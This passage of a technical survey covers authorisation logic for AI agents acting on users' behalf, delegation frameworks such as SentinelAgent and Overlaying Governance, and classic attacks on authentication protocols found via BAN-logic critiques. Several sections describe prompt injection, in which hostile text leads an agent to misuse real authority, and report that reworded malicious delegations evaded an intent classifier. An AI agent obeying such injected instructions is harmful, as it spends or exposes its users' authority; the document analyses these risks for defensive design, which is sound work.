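S can now certify that G speaks for Alice on orders up to $2,000, and G can certify that `K_H` speaks for G on orders up to $500. A $300 order from H is in both sets and reaches line 9. An $800 order stops before line 7 because H does not speak for G on orders that large. An order passes only if it is in both sets, so H's limit is the smaller of the two amounts, $500.

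M does not have to check that G's certificate is narrower than S's. If G wrote $10,000 in H's certificate, an order for $6,000 would establish `G says r` but not `Alice says r`, because G speaks for Alice only up to $2,000. The rule limits authority at every step, even if the agents that write the certificates are careless or dishonest.

Roles are another way to reduce authority. A principal can act in a role, written `Alice as Buyer`, that has fewer powers than the principal. S certifies that G speaks for `Alice as Buyer`, and M's access-control list permits that role to order up to $2,000. Someone who has only the role cannot recover Alice's full authority from it. But the limit is now in M's list rather than in the token, so another merchant might give the same role different powers. G would also need a new role, known to M, for each limit it set on a sub-agent.

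Neither method records who acted. By line 8 the request has become Alice's, and G and H no longer appear in it. Abadi and colleagues therefore define a compound principal, `B for A`, which makes a request when B says that A makes it and A has delegated to B. M can then list `G for Alice` separately from Alice. M could refuse an agent known to be compromised, even if Alice still trusts it. M could also give an agent more access than its user has. Their example is a file server that lets a trusted machine read a program which the user may run but not read, on the assumption that the machine will only run it.

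When an agent G acting for Alice delegates to a sub-agent H, the principal becomes `H for (G for Alice)`. If the brackets are moved to give `(H for G) for Alice`, H need not check that Alice ever delegated to G, or even that Alice exists. Abadi and colleagues show that the first form implies the second, but not the other way round.

### Limits on a total

Restricted delegation handles Alice's limit on each order but not her weekly limit. Suppose G gives three sub-agents certificates for $2,000 a week each. Each certificate is within G's own $5,000 limit, but the three sub-agents can spend $6,000 between them because each order is within the set on which its sender may speak.

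G could divide the money in advance, for example into $2,000, $2,000 and $1,000. This is safe if G does it honestly, but M cannot tell from any one certificate whether G has done so. It is also wasteful, because the third sub-agent may run out while the others still have money, and G has nothing left for its own orders.

The logic misses the problem because its premises never wear out. Once M has the premise that H may order, it can use that premise in a thousand proofs. Linear logic changes this by treating a premise as something that a proof uses up. Let S issue 50 units a week, each good for $100, and let M's rule be:

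```
three units, and a request for $300 from an authorised agent
------------------------------------------------------------
           accept the request and use up the units
```

The sub-agents share a pool of 50 units, each worth $100, and each sub-agent may use up to 20. If the first two spend $2,000 each, 10 units remain. The third can still order $1,000 worth of goods, but there is no proof that a $2,000 order is authorised, because that would take 20 units. In ordinary logic, the same 20 units could be reused to prove that all three $2,000 orders are authorised.

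Linear logic makes the weekly limit part of the proof, but it does not prevent copying. If a unit is a signed message, two sub-agents may hold copies of it and use it at the same time. Somebody has to record each unit as used at the moment M accepts the order, and restore it if the order falls through. M can keep this record if it receives all the orders. If Alice's limit covered several merchants, they would need a shared record.

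A more direct method is to let the policy refer to the running total. *Stateful Authorization Logic* presents BL, a logic that combines `says` with state predicates, which are conditions on the state of the system. An earlier version of the paper adds explicit time as well and mentions a file system, PCFS, that can enforce BL policies. Its case study concerns rules for access to sensitive US intelligence information. In a logic of this kind, M's rule could be:

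```
Alice controls (order for n dollars)
    if  spent this week = m   and   m + n ≤ 5,000
```

A proof that uses this rule is valid only while the total is m. Suppose Alice's agents have spent $4,000 when two orders for $900 arrive together. If M checks both before recording either, each appears to bring the total to $4,900, but the actual total becomes $5,800. To prevent this, M's software must check the total and add the new order as one indivisible operation, which no rule in the policy guarantees.

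### Axioms with unexpected consequences

*Variations in Access Control Logic* (Abadi, 2008) compares possible axioms for `says`, including some suggested by delegation and by the principle of least privilege, which holds that a principal should have only the powers its task requires. The comparison is useful because an axiom that looks harmless by itself can give principals far too much power when combined with others.

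If an access-control logic has the axiom that every principal says every true statement, and also the classical rule that every statement is either true or false, then whenever a principal G says s, either s is true or G says everything. To see why, suppose G says s but s is false. Then "not s" is true, so by the axiom G also says "not s". G has contradicted itself, and in these logics a principal that says a contradiction says everything.

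Suppose G wrongly reports that a parcel has arrived. M could then conclude that G has placed every order M would accept from it. If G speaks for Alice without restriction, M could also conclude that Alice has placed every order M would accept from her. Such a rule would be disastrous for a language-model agent that makes ordinary mistakes. Many later authorisation logics are constructive, meaning that they do not assume every statement is either true or false. This blocks the argument at the step that divides it into two cases.

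Abadi and colleagues' own model has a similar oddity. They define the truth of `says` through possible worlds, but whether one principal speaks for another is the same in every world. As a result, `S says (K_G speaks for G)` can hold in the model only if `K_G` already speaks for G or S says everything. Their axioms are too weak to prove this, so a server that reasons only from the axioms is unaffected. But the model represents ordinary certificates poorly, because a certificate is meant to give M new information.

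Testing a policy on sample requests may not expose such problems. Non-interference theorems offer a more general check by giving conditions on a policy under which nothing one principal says can affect whether a given conclusion follows. For instance, M's administrator might want to know whether H could ever sign anything that helps to change Alice's delivery address.

For a suitable constructive logic, the argument depends on cut elimination, a proof that every derivation can be rewritten without intermediate lemmas, so that it uses only formulas already contained in the policy, the certificates or the conclusion. The administrator can then look for a path through those formulas from H's statements to the address. If there is none, no certificate H invents will create one, so the administrator does not need to try them all.

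The guarantee covers only influence that passes through the logic. H can still send G a persuasive message, and G may respond by signing a request that H could not have made itself. In the formal policy, this counts as G's request. A non-interference theorem therefore does not protect against prompt injection, in which hostile text causes an agent to misuse authority it really has.

### Letting the requester find the proof

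M can easily check each line of a derivation, but finding the derivation may be much harder. Abadi and colleagues show that no algorithm can decide validity for all formulas in their calculus of principals. Even the narrower problem of checking a requester against an access-control list takes exponential time in their general version.

Abadi and colleagues restrict the problem further to obtain a practical algorithm. A requester such as `H for G for Alice` must match an entry of the same length, position by position. It would match `Agents for Agents for Alice` if H and G both belong to the group Agents. An entry can also allow a chain of any length. They prove that, under these restrictions, the algorithm grants exactly the requests that follow from the policy in their model.

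Proof-carrying authorisation keeps the richer logic and gives the search to the requester. In the Alice example:

1. M tells H what it must prove, namely r, together with a fresh nonce.
2. H collects the certificates from S and G and looks for a derivation.
3. H sends M its signed request, the certificates and the derivation.
4. M checks the signatures, the nonce and the expiry dates. It then checks that each line follows by a permitted rule, that every premise is either in M's own policy or in a verified certificate, and that the last line is the request H actually made.

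M does not need to trust H's search. H might even use a language model for it, since an invented step would lead only to a refusal. This follows a principle that Lampson and colleagues applied in their system. Gathering the evidence for a decision may involve databases and distant servers, but a very simple algorithm can check the result, and only that algorithm, the cryptography and the keys need to be trustworthy.

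H's proof expires when its shortest-lived premise does. If S's token is valid for a week and G's certificate for an hour, H can use the proof for only an hour. M must still choose its policy carefully, because a checker will accept a valid proof from the premise that S may appoint anyone to speak for Alice, even if S doesn't deserve that trust.

### A permission graph for agents

Some recent work on AI agents represents delegation as links in a graph rather than as formulas. In relation-based access control, a path of relations can give a user access to a document, for example through a team that owns its folder. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) adds agents to such graphs without rewriting an organisation's existing rules for people.

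They distinguish six types of delegation:

- full delegation, which corresponds to unrestricted "speaks for"
- scoped delegation, which covers only some actions or resources
- conditional delegation, for example only inside a company network
- depth-bounded delegation, which limits how many times agents may pass authority on
- temporal delegation, which holds only within a stated period
- group delegation, which requires several principals to approve

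An agent can use a resource only if a chain of delegations connects it to a person who may use that resource. The agent must also have an active session in a scope, such as a project or department, that includes the resource. It loses access if either the delegation or the session ends.

Ibrahim and Li prove that adding agents leaves the permissions of all existing users unchanged. They also prove what they call agent authorisation soundness, which means that if an agent has a permission on an object, then some person had that permission under the original rules, a chain of valid delegations runs from that person to the agent, and the agent has an active session in a compatible scope.

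The proofs assume that agents are a new type, separate from every existing user, and that each chain starts from people who already hold the permission. Permissions inherited from a folder must already have been inherited in the same way. The new definitions must not clash with existing names or refer to one another in circles. An engineer can check these conditions in the written policy. Protecting the running system also requires that every access attempt go through an enforcement point and that the delegations in the graph be genuine.

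The soundness theorem guarantees that some authorised person has delegated to the agent, but not that the agent is currently working for that person. Suppose G serves both Alice and Bob, and only Bob may read a certain contract. G requests the contract while working for Alice. The theorem's conditions still hold, because Bob has delegated to G and G has an active session in the right department. In the logic of Abadi and colleagues, M could list `G for Bob` and refuse `G for Alice`. Ibrahim and Li's published schema does not make this distinction, because it links a session to an agent and not to a user.

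The same schema uses one delegation relation for every permission. An agent that Alice engaged only to read documents could therefore also edit them if Alice can, unless a condition attached to the delegation prevents it. The theorem requires any such condition to hold, but it does not require a delegation to have one. Ibrahim and Li leave a formal treatment of scope attenuation to future work. They also do not claim a general counting operator, so the framework would not by itself stop three sub-agents from spending $6,000.

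To measure speed, Ibrahim and Li generated artificial data modelled on Google Drive and Slack, the largest set with 1,000 users and about 786,000 relations. They ran each version with and without agents on a laptop-class processor. The runs with agents mixed 80% permission checks with 20% changes to the graph. The median check in these runs took less than 7 milliseconds, at most 1.32 times as long as without agents. Average times rose by a factor of up to 2.2 because some checks in the larger graphs were much slower. Ibrahim and Li also checked a small set of decisions for correctness by hand. The experiments support the claim that such checks are fast enough to run on every request, but they did not test real agents under attack.

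### A trusted service for chains of agents

*SentinelAgent* (Patil, April 2026) describes a more centralised model for US federal agencies whose AI agents pass work to contractors and to one another. A Delegation Authority Service, an ordinary program with no language model, issues every delegation token, and agents cannot sign delegations themselves. Each token lists the permitted actions, the purpose of the task, the policies that apply and an expiry time. It also contains a hash of the previous token, so an auditor can follow the chain back to a person.

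Patil defines seven properties. The one closest to restricted delegation, called P1, requires each agent's permitted actions to be a subset of those of the agent before it. If `σ_i` is the set in the i-th token, then:

```
σ_(i+1) ⊆ σ_i
```

The service makes this comparison before it signs. With restricted "speaks for", an excessive certificate is harmless because the excess has no effect on the proof, but here the limit holds only if the service refuses to issue such a certificate. Patil acknowledges that the properties are design guarantees that depend on a correct implementation, much as a program's safety may depend on a correct compiler.

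Patil also modelled the design in TLA+, a language for specifying systems, and used a program to check every state the model could reach. The largest version had 2,744,789 states, and none violated P1 or the other five properties that have yes-or-no answers. This is good evidence against design mistakes that would show up in a model of that size. The check did not test the service's code, and Patil assumed that an attacker had not taken over the service.

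P1 also does not rule out the overspending in Alice's case. It compares only consecutive tokens in one chain, but G's three sub-agents are in three different chains. Each allowance of $2,000 is smaller than G's $5,000, so the service could approve all three without violating P1.

The remaining property is intent, meaning whether a sub-agent's task still serves the user's purpose. Patil treats this as probabilistic and checks it with keyword filters and a language classifier. The classifier detected 1.7% of malicious delegations at first, and 88.3% after training on 190 examples of government delegation. However, 20 of 23 instructions got through when attackers reworded them skilfully.

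Patil combines the intent check with limits on which operations an agent may call and what types of output it may return. Together, the check and the limits stopped all 150 attacks in Patil's own benchmark of 516 scenarios, with no false alarms. Because Patil designed both the system and the test, this is weak evidence of how the system would perform against attackers who have studied it. The result for reworded instructions suggests that authority limits would often have to contain the damage after the intent check had failed.

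*SentinelAgent* and *Overlaying Governance* are preprints, and neither is known to have passed peer review. Ibrahim and Li prove theorems by hand about any policy that meets their conditions, while Patil exhaustively searches finite models of one design.

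## Errors made when a protocol is translated into formulas by hand

The proofs about Alice's token start from formulas, but M receives a string of bits. Someone has to decide that those bits mean "G may order for Alice up to $2,000". Burrows and colleagues called this step idealisation, and neither BAN logic nor the access-control logics have a rule that checks it. In the early 1990s, critics produced protocols that passed a BAN analysis although an attacker could break them, and researchers disagreed about whether to blame the logic or the people using it.

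### Why somebody has to interpret the messages

Suppose a server sends B the message `{A, K_AB}K_BS`, which is A's name and a new key, encrypted under the key that B shares with the server. A name followed by a random number is neither true nor false, so the analyst cannot apply the rules of BAN logic to it. The analyst therefore replaces the message with an idealised form, `{good(K_AB)}K_BS`, where `good(K_AB)` means "`K_AB` is a good key for A and B". This statement is not in the original message, so the analyst has to infer it from the purpose of the protocol. Burrows and colleagues accept that nobody can work out the idealised form of a message from that one step alone.

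They also thought that designers should instead start from the formulas and derive the bits, because they would make fewer mistakes. They regarded the idealised version as the real specification and the published messages as only one way of encoding it. But an analyst checking whether an existing protocol is safe has only the published messages to start from.

Syverson and Cervesato (2001), in *The Logic of Authentication Protocols*, work through the Needham–Schroeder protocol, in which a server gives A a new key for talking to B. The server's message and its idealised form are:

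```
message:     {N_A, B, K_AB, {K_AB, A}K_BS}K_AS
idealised:   {N_A, good(K_AB), fresh(K_AB), {good(K_AB)}K_BS}K_AS
```

The analyst has added two claims, that the key is good and that it is fresh. The analyst has also removed A's opening request because it is unencrypted. At the end of the protocol, B sends A a nonce `N_B` and A returns `N_B − 1`. The idealised reply contains `N_B` instead, because BAN logic has no rule for deriving the freshness of `N_B − 1` from that of `N_B`.

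Without that subtraction, an attacker could send B's own challenge back and B might mistake it for A's answer, as Abadi and Needham explain in *Prudent Engineering Practice for Cryptographic Protocols* (1994). In the idealised version, the labels "from A" and "from B" distinguish the two messages. If a programmer left out the subtraction and the analyst kept the labels, the proof would be identical.

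The logic cannot detect such an error because its first step after each message is "Q sees X", where X is already the analyst's formula. Every later rule derives formulas from other formulas. A soundness theorem has the same limit because it also starts from the formulas. Burrows and colleagues give a guideline for choosing X, but applying it takes the same understanding of the protocol that the analysis is supposed to test. Thomas Woo and Simon Lam rejected idealisation for this reason. Rubin and Honeyman (1993), in *Formal Methods for the Analysis of Authentication Protocols*, quote their complaint about a "potentially large semantic gap" between the original protocol and the idealised one.

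### The Otway–Rees protocol and a substituted name

In 1987, Otway and Rees published a protocol that lets A and B obtain a shared key from a server S. A and B each already share a key with S. In the messages below, R is a number that identifies the run.

```
(1)  A → B:  R, A, B, {N_A, R, A, B}K_AS
(2)  B → S:  R, A, B, {N_A, R, A, B}K_AS, {N_B, R, A, B}K_BS
(3)  S → B:  R, {N_A, K_AB}K_AS, {N_B, K_AB}K_BS
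(4)  B → A:  R, {N_A, K_AB}K_AS
```

B cannot read A's encrypted part, so it adds a similar part of its own and sends both to S. S decrypts them, checks that they match, and creates the key `K_AB`. Burrows and colleagues idealise S's reply as:

```
{N_A, good(K_AB), B said (R, A, B)}K_AS,
{N_B, good(K_AB), A said (R, A, B)}K_BS
```

In the proof for A, A recognises S's key and concludes that S said the first line. `N_A` is fresh, so S still believes what it said. A assumes that S has jurisdiction over keys for A and B, and therefore believes `good(K_AB)`. B reasons in the same way from the second line.

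Boyd and Mao (1994), in *On a Limitation of BAN Logic*, presented two examples to show that BAN logic can easily approve protocols that are unsound in practice. In their attack on Otway–Rees, C is a dishonest user who also shares a key with S. C intercepts message 2, replaces B's name where it stands unencrypted, and substitutes an encrypted part of its own:

```
(2′)  C → S:  R, A, C, {N_A, R, A, B}K_AS, {N_C, R, A, B}K_CS
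(3′)  S → C:  R, {N_A, K_AB}K_AS, {N_C, K_AB}K_CS
(4′)  C → A:  R, {N_A, K_AB}K_AS
```

S uses the unencrypted names to look up the keys, so it decrypts the last part of message 2′ with C's key. Both encrypted parts then contain the same R, A and B. If S compares only these, it finds no fault and issues a key. A receives its own nonce back and accepts the key for talking to B, but C is the other holder of the key. B's request never reached S. If S also compares the encrypted names with the unencrypted ones, it finds C in one place and B in the other, and the attack fails.

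Both versions of the server have the same idealised protocol and so the same proof. In a reply published in the same conference volume, van Oorschot, in *An Alternate Explanation of two BAN-logic “failures”*, argues that the logic nevertheless distinguishes them, through this assumption in the proof:

```
A believes (S controls good(K_AB))
```

By making this assumption, A relies on the server to authenticate B. A server that compares only the encrypted names does not do this reliably, so A should not trust it to do so, and the proof no longer applies. The assumption fails if C can fool the server even once because, as Syverson and Cervesato explain, a principal that controls a statement cannot be mistaken when it asserts it.

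This is a fair defence of the rules, but Burrows and colleagues say only that S checks whether the components match in the encrypted messages. Read literally, this is the inadequate check. Their description of the protocol makes their assumption about S false, and the analysis gave them no reason to compare the two.

The fault is arguably also in the idealisation. The formula `B said (R, A, B)` corresponds to nothing in S's reply, which contains only a nonce and a key. Burrows and colleagues included it because S would not have replied if the parts had not matched. In the attack, S does reply, but the part it attributes to B came from C. B did send R, A and B in the message that C intercepted, so the formula happens to be true, but nothing that S received supports it. The analysts had assumed that S's check was adequate and written its result into the idealised message.

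### The nonce that did not seem to need encryption

After their proof, Burrows and colleagues remark that B need not encrypt `N_B` in message 2, because the proof uses `N_B` only to show B that the server's reply is recent. A nonce sent unencrypted does this just as well, provided that the server encrypts it in the reply. B's part of message 2 would then be `N_B, {R, A, B}K_BS`, and B would reach the same final beliefs.

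Boyd and Mao showed that the change makes the protocol insecure, even if S performs the stricter comparison of names. One way to exploit it is for C to open two runs with B, the first in A's name and the second in its own:

```
C → B:  R1, A, B, rubbish
B → S:  R1, A, B, rubbish, N1, {R1, A, B}K_BS              (C intercepts)
C → B:  R2, C, B, {N_C, R2, C, B}K_CS
B → S:  R2, C, B, {N_C, R2, C, B}K_CS, N2, {R2, C, B}K_BS  (C intercepts)
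C → S:  R2, C, B, {N_C, R2, C, B}K_CS, N1, {R2, C, B}K_BS
S → B:  R2, {N_C, K}K_CS, {N1, K}K_BS                      (C intercepts)
C → B:  R1, rubbish, {N1, K}K_BS
```

C can start with meaningless data in the part meant for S under A's key, because B cannot read that part. C makes the important change in the fifth message, replacing `N2` with `N1`. S receives a consistent request for a key between C and B and grants it. B receives `N1` back, associates it with the run that carried A's name, and accepts K for talking to A. C also has K and can now pose as A. Paulson's *The Descent of BAN* describes an attack in the other direction, in which an intruder poses as B to A while B is absent.

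In the original protocol, B could also use the nonce `N_B` to work out which two principals the new key was for, a function that the proof did not record. This was possible because B encrypted `N_B` together with the names A and B in message 2, and S encrypted it together with the key in message 3. Without the encryption in message 2, the nonce still shows that the reply is recent but no longer identifies the principals. Van Oorschot explains that B, on receiving message 3, can conclude that the key is fresh and that S means to give it to one other party, but cannot tell who that party is.

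The idealised message still contains `good(K_AB)`, which names A and B, so Van Oorschot regards the idealisation as incorrect for the simplified protocol. To prevent such mistakes, he proposes that analysts write a key as shared by A and B only if the sender and the intended recipient can both determine who A and B are. They can do so directly, from names bound to the key by encryption, or indirectly, through a nonce already bound to the names or through another shared secret. He also recommends dropping the subscript from `K_AB` during analysis, because it describes the parties the designer had in mind, who may not be the ones that end up with the key.

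### How far van Oorschot's reply succeeds

The proof for the original protocol depends on a false assumption about the server, and the proof for the simplified one begins with an incorrect formula, but the inferences in both are valid. To that extent, van Oorschot is right that the logic is not "fatally deficient". The logic also deserves some credit for making the analyst write down the assumption about the server, so that a reviewer can question it.

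Boyd and Mao's claim, however, was about what happens when people use the logic, and their examples support it. The inventors of BAN logic studied Otway–Rees closely and recommended an unsafe change based on their analysis. Abadi and Needham later admitted that they had been "rather bold in the idealization of this protocol", perhaps from inexperience, and less practised analysts are unlikely to do better.

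Van Oorschot's guideline would have caught the error in the simplified protocol. But to follow it, the analyst must trace how each message ties a nonce to a pair of names and check whether an attacker could break the tie, which is most of the work of finding the attack and is done outside the logic. The guideline is also only a necessary condition, and it covers only formulas about shared keys. Van Oorschot concludes that idealisation "appears difficult to automate or prove correct" and remains the most critical step. A BAN proof is therefore useful evidence that a protocol's freshness and trust assumptions fit together, but it gives little protection against a misreading of the messages.

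### Nessett's published key

D. M. Nessett had raised a different objection in 1990. In his example, which Rubin and Honeyman reproduce, A chooses a key and sends it to B under A's signature, and B answers with a nonce encrypted under that key:

```
A → B:  {N_A, K_AB}K_A⁻¹          idealised:  {N_A, good(K_AB)}K_A⁻¹
B → A:  {N_B}K_AB                 idealised:  {good(K_AB)}K_AB
```

Anyone can read the first message with A's public key, so A has published `K_AB`, which it means to keep secret. The proof still succeeds, because B knows A's public key, accepts `N_A` as fresh, and trusts A to choose good keys, and so derives `good(K_AB)`. A believes `good(K_AB)` from the start because it created the key. If A also treats the key as fresh, it can conclude from the second message that B believes the key is good. Nessett concluded that the logic was flawed because it cannot establish that private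 information stays private.

Burrows and colleagues replied that the fault lay in the assumption that A believes `good(K_AB)`. They wrote that this is plainly inconsistent with a protocol in which A publishes the key, and that although their formalism does not reveal the inconsistency, it is "not beyond the wit of man to notice". They had also excluded the unauthorised release of secrets from the logic's scope from the start. Paulson defends that exclusion, arguing that cryptanalysts already knew how to investigate secrecy, whereas BAN logic supplied the missing precise way to reason about freshness and authenticity. He acknowledges that the logic could "verify" any protocol that broadcast its key in clear, since the analyst discards unencrypted text before the proof begins.

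Einar Snekkenes offered another diagnosis, according to Rubin and Honeyman. He compared a BAN proof to a partial correctness proof for a program, which shows that if the program produces a result, the result is correct. Under his definition, a protocol step terminates only if no contradiction can be derived after it, and Nessett's protocol fails this test.

The rejoinder is convincing on scope, but it understates a difficulty with the assumption. By definition, `good(K_AB)` means that nobody else will ever discover the key, even as a result of the protocol's own messages. A cannot know that when it creates the key, so an analyst who lists `good(K_AB)` among the initial assumptions has assumed part of what the protocol ought to establish. The conflict is obvious in a two-message protocol, but it may not be in a system with forty message types and several log files.

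For each secret in the assumptions, the analyst can do a simple check outside the logic by listing every message that contains the secret and working out who holds a key that opens the message. In Alice's case, the derivation about G's order assumes that nobody else discovers G's private key. If G writes that key to a debugging log that its sub-agents can read, each of them can sign orders as G, even though every step of the derivation still follows from the assumptions.

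### A token that does not name its agent

Alice's token as described so far contains both G's name and G's public key. Suppose that S's programmers leave them out to save space. The design diagram shows an arrow from S to G with the label "token for G", and the analyst, who works from the diagram, writes the name back in:

```
actual token:      {may order for Alice up to $2,000, t_S}K_S⁻¹
faulty formula:    {G may order for Alice up to $2,000, t_S}K_S⁻¹
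correct formula:   {some agent may order for Alice up to $2,000, t_S}K_S⁻¹
```

M can start from the faulty formula, repeat the earlier six-line derivation and conclude "M believes (G may order for Alice up to $2,000)". All the rules apply correctly, and the three assumptions about S's key, the timestamp and S's jurisdiction may all be true.

With the correct formula, M can still establish that S signed the statement recently and believes it. The jurisdiction assumption no longer applies, because it concerned statements about a particular agent. Even if M also trusts S on whether some agent may order, M learns only that such an agent exists, not that the agent is G. M therefore cannot reach the proof's intended conclusion.

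The lost conclusion matters in practice. Suppose G passes the token to a sub-agent, H, so that H can ask M for a price. H keeps a copy and later sends M its own order for $1,900, with M's fresh nonce and H's genuine signature, which M can verify because H has bought from it before. According to the faulty model, M should refuse because H placed the order using G's permission. But the token contains no name or key that M's program can compare with H's, so the program accepts the valid token and signature and ships the goods to H.

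M's owners might read the token as "whoever presents this may order for Alice", which makes it a bearer token. This reading is consistent. It lets M conclude that G may order when G presents the token, but M must conclude the same about H or a thief. The system's safety then depends on keeping the token secret, although G has to reveal it to M with every order. An analyst who adopts this reading has to check who else can see the token, and Nessett's protocol would fail this kind of check.

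Experienced designers have made the same omission. Abadi and Needham describe a protocol by Denning and Sacco, the researchers who had found the replay problem in Needham–Schroeder. A sends B a new key and a timestamp, signs them, and encrypts the result with B's public key:

```
A → B:  {{K_AB, T_A}K_A⁻¹}K_B
```

The intended meaning is roughly "at time `T_A`, A says that `K_AB` is a good key for A and B", but the signed part does not contain B's name. B can therefore remove the outer encryption, encrypt the signed part again with the public key of a third principal, C, and send it to C. Until the timestamp expires, C will believe that A wants to talk to it and may encrypt confidential data under a key that B also holds. An idealisation based on the intended meaning would hide the problem because it would include B's name.

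Woo and Lam, who had objected to idealisation, also published a protocol with a missing name. B tests whether A is present by sending a nonce, which A encrypts under the key it shares with S. B forwards the answer to S for checking, and S returns `{N_B}K_BS`, the nonce alone under B's key. Abadi and Needham show how an intruder C can pose as A by opening two runs with B at about the same time, one in A's name and one in its own. In both runs, C answers with the nonce meant for A, encrypted under C's own key. S decrypts the answer from C's run and sends the nonce back to B. The reply contains the nonce B issued for A and no name, so B concludes that A is present. If S included A's name in replies about A, B could distinguish them from replies about C.

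### Five kinds of translation error

The faults in these protocols fall into five kinds, which can overlap. For instance, an analyst who writes "G" into a token without a name both adds content and overlooks a missing identity. The last column's examples for Alice's token are invented.

| Error | In a published protocol | In a token for Alice's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Content added | The idealised Otway–Rees reply includes `B said (R, A, B)`; the real one has a nonce and a key | The token contains `limit: 2000`; the formula reads "$2,000 an order" |
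| Content dropped | The idealised Needham–Schroeder reply omits the subtraction from the nonce | The token covers office supplies only; the formula covers any order |
| Identity not bound | In simplified Otway–Rees, nothing ties B's nonce to A's name | The token carries neither G's name nor G's key |
| Intention stated as fact | The analysis treats a key that S is about to distribute as one A and B already share | The formula says that Alice approved the limit, because S's web page is supposed to ask her |
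| Unchecked assumption | A trusts S to authenticate B, but S compares only the encrypted names | M trusts S about Alice's permissions, but S issues tokens without checking who has logged in |

If an analyst drops evidence from the formulas, such as an unencrypted name, the recipient can usually prove less. Dropping a restriction on a permission, however, makes the proof authorise more than the token does. Omission can also hide a leak, as when the dropped text contains the key. An analyst who follows BAN's practice of ignoring unencrypted text may therefore avoid overstating what the recipient can believe but still miss what an attacker can learn.

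A formula that looks harmless can treat an intention as a fact. Burrows and colleagues assume that, at the start of Otway–Rees, S believes `good(K_AB)`, and explain that S knows a key "which is to become" a shared secret. Van Oorschot points out that the formula is defined differently, as a claim that A and B may already use the key. The assumption therefore hides the fact that S still has to make sure it gives the key only to A and B, which S fails to do in Boyd and Mao's attack.

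### Putting the meaning into the message

Abadi and Needham proposed to prevent such errors through better protocol design. Their first principle, often called the explicitness principle, is that the interpretation of a message should depend only on its content. The designer should be able to write down an English sentence that gives the meaning, and every element of that sentence should be represented in the message. A more specific principle follows for names: if a principal's identity is essential to the meaning, the message should include it. They apply this to Otway–Rees:

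```
(1)  A → B:  A, B, N_A
(2)  B → S:  A, B, N_A, N_B
(3)  S → B:  {N_A, A, B, K_AB}K_AS, {N_B, A, B, K_AB}K_BS
(4)  B → A:  {N_A, A, B, K_AB}K_AS
```

The new version prevents both attacks and encrypts less than the original, since the first two messages are now entirely in clear. If C puts its own name in place of B's in message 2, S makes a key for A and C and includes both names in the reply, so A sees C's name where it expected B's. If C moves a nonce from one of B's runs to another, the reply to B contains C's name instead of A's. S no longer has to compare two encrypted copies of the names, a step that the original analysis took on trust.

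Idealisation also becomes easier. The analyst can obtain `good(K_AB)` for A and B by reading the names and the key from the same encrypted part, without tracing a nonce through earlier messages, but must still know that S uses this format only to introduce keys. Abadi and Needham cover this with a further principle, that a recipient should be able to tell which encoding a message uses.

For Alice's token, the principle requires S to sign something close to the full sentence:

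```
{permission to order; agent: G; agent's key: K_G; customer: Alice;
 merchant: M; at most 2,000 US dollars per order; signed at t_S}K_S⁻¹
```

An analyst can now translate the token almost field by field, and a reviewer can check the translation against the token without consulting the diagram. M's program can also refuse H, because the token contains the key needed to verify the order. The merchant's name prevents M from using the token at another shop, much as the MCP rules require a server to reject tokens issued for somebody else.

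Unchecked assumptions are harder to remove in this way. Abadi and Needham ask designers to set out the conditions for acting on a message and the reasons for each trust relation, but accept that those reasons rest on judgement and policy rather than logic. They say their principles are neither necessary nor sufficient for correctness. The field "agent: G" doesn't help M if M's program never reads it. In Nessett's protocol, A would still be publishing the key even if it added both names to its signed message.

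## What attack-finding tools and machine translation add

Explicit messages are easier to idealise, but the analyst still has to judge what each one means. With an automated protocol prover, the analyst instead writes a more concrete description of what each party sends, receives and checks. The program then looks for a sequence of events in which an attacker defeats a stated goal, and if it finds one, it outputs the attack message by message. Several groups have recently tried to get language models to write these descriptions.

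### An attacker who controls the network

Most of these provers assume the attacker that Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao described in 1983. This attacker can read, block or replay any message and send its own messages to anyone, but it cannot decrypt a message or produce a signature without the right key. Researchers call this a symbolic model because it treats a message as an expression, such as `{order, N_M}K_G⁻¹`, rather than a string of bits.

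Paulson (1998), in *The Inductive Approach to Verifying Cryptographic Protocols*, defines the attacker's powers with two operations. Let H be every message sent so far, together with whatever the attacker knew at the start. `analz H` is everything the attacker can get out of H by splitting messages and decrypting them with keys it has. `synth` is everything it can build from a set of pieces by joining them and encrypting them with keys from the same set. At any moment, the attacker may send any message in:

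```
synth(analz H)
```

Suppose the attacker has recorded one of G's orders to M. Signing a message does not encrypt it, so `analz H` contains the text of the token, the order and the nonce. The attacker can resend the signed messages whole or mix them with pieces from other runs. It cannot sign a new order as G, because `K_G⁻¹` is not in `analz H` unless G has leaked it.

Paulson also assumes that recipients never mistake one kind of component for another, such as a nonce for a key, although some published attacks depend on such confusion. For AI agents, a larger omission is prompt injection. *AgentRFC* (2026) points out that a tool's reply in MCP is natural-language text that the language model takes into its reasoning. Provers like Tamarin and ProVerif target secrecy and authentication. In their models, a web page containing an instruction for G to buy a games console is ordinary data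 that the attacker can deliver, and it affects G only if the analyst writes a rule specifying the effect.

### What Tamarin and ProVerif take in and return

Analysts have used Tamarin on the web encryption standard TLS 1.3, on contactless card payments and on 5G authentication, and have found attacks with it, according to Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MASTA*. Its input consists of rules, which describe what the parties can do, and lemmas, which state the goals. In simplified notation, the rule by which M accepts an order might be:

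```
[ Waiting(M, N_M),  In({T}K_S⁻¹, {order, N_M}K_G⁻¹) ]
      --[ Accepted(M, G, order) ]->
[ Shipped(M, order) ]
```

The first line lists what must be in place before M can act. `In` stands for a message from the network, which the attacker controls. The middle line is an entry that Tamarin adds to the trace, its record of the run. The last line lists the results. Applying the rule uses up `Waiting(M, N_M)`, so M can accept only one order for each nonce.

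Lemmas refer to the entries in the trace. M's owners might want this one:

```
whenever   Accepted(M, G, order)   occurs,
           Ordered(G, M, order)    occurred earlier
```

By default, Tamarin checks whether a lemma holds in every possible trace, and either proves it or returns a counterexample trace that shows the attack. An analyst can also write an "exists-trace" lemma, which holds if at least one trace of a certain kind is possible. *PRA-TLS* (2026), which concerns a protocol for proving what software a client is running, has a lemma of the first type stating that the verifier must have issued a nonce before accepting evidence that contains it. "Verified" then means that this holds in every trace the model allows, and the result does not cover traces that the rules leave out.

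ProVerif takes a protocol written as a set of communicating processes. *CrypFormBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "the client sends a hash of n", which becomes `out(c, hash(n))` in ProVerif's language. ProVerif translates the processes into logical clauses about what the attacker can learn, and reports that a property holds, that it fails, or that it could not decide.

Both provers can handle any number of simultaneous runs, whereas Patil's TLA+ check of SentinelAgent covered only models of a fixed size. Allowing unlimited runs means the provers' search may never finish. Human experts have trouble with these tools too. When Li, Zhang and colleagues ran 3,590 publicly available model files written for seven provers, 972 produced errors and 781 timed out.

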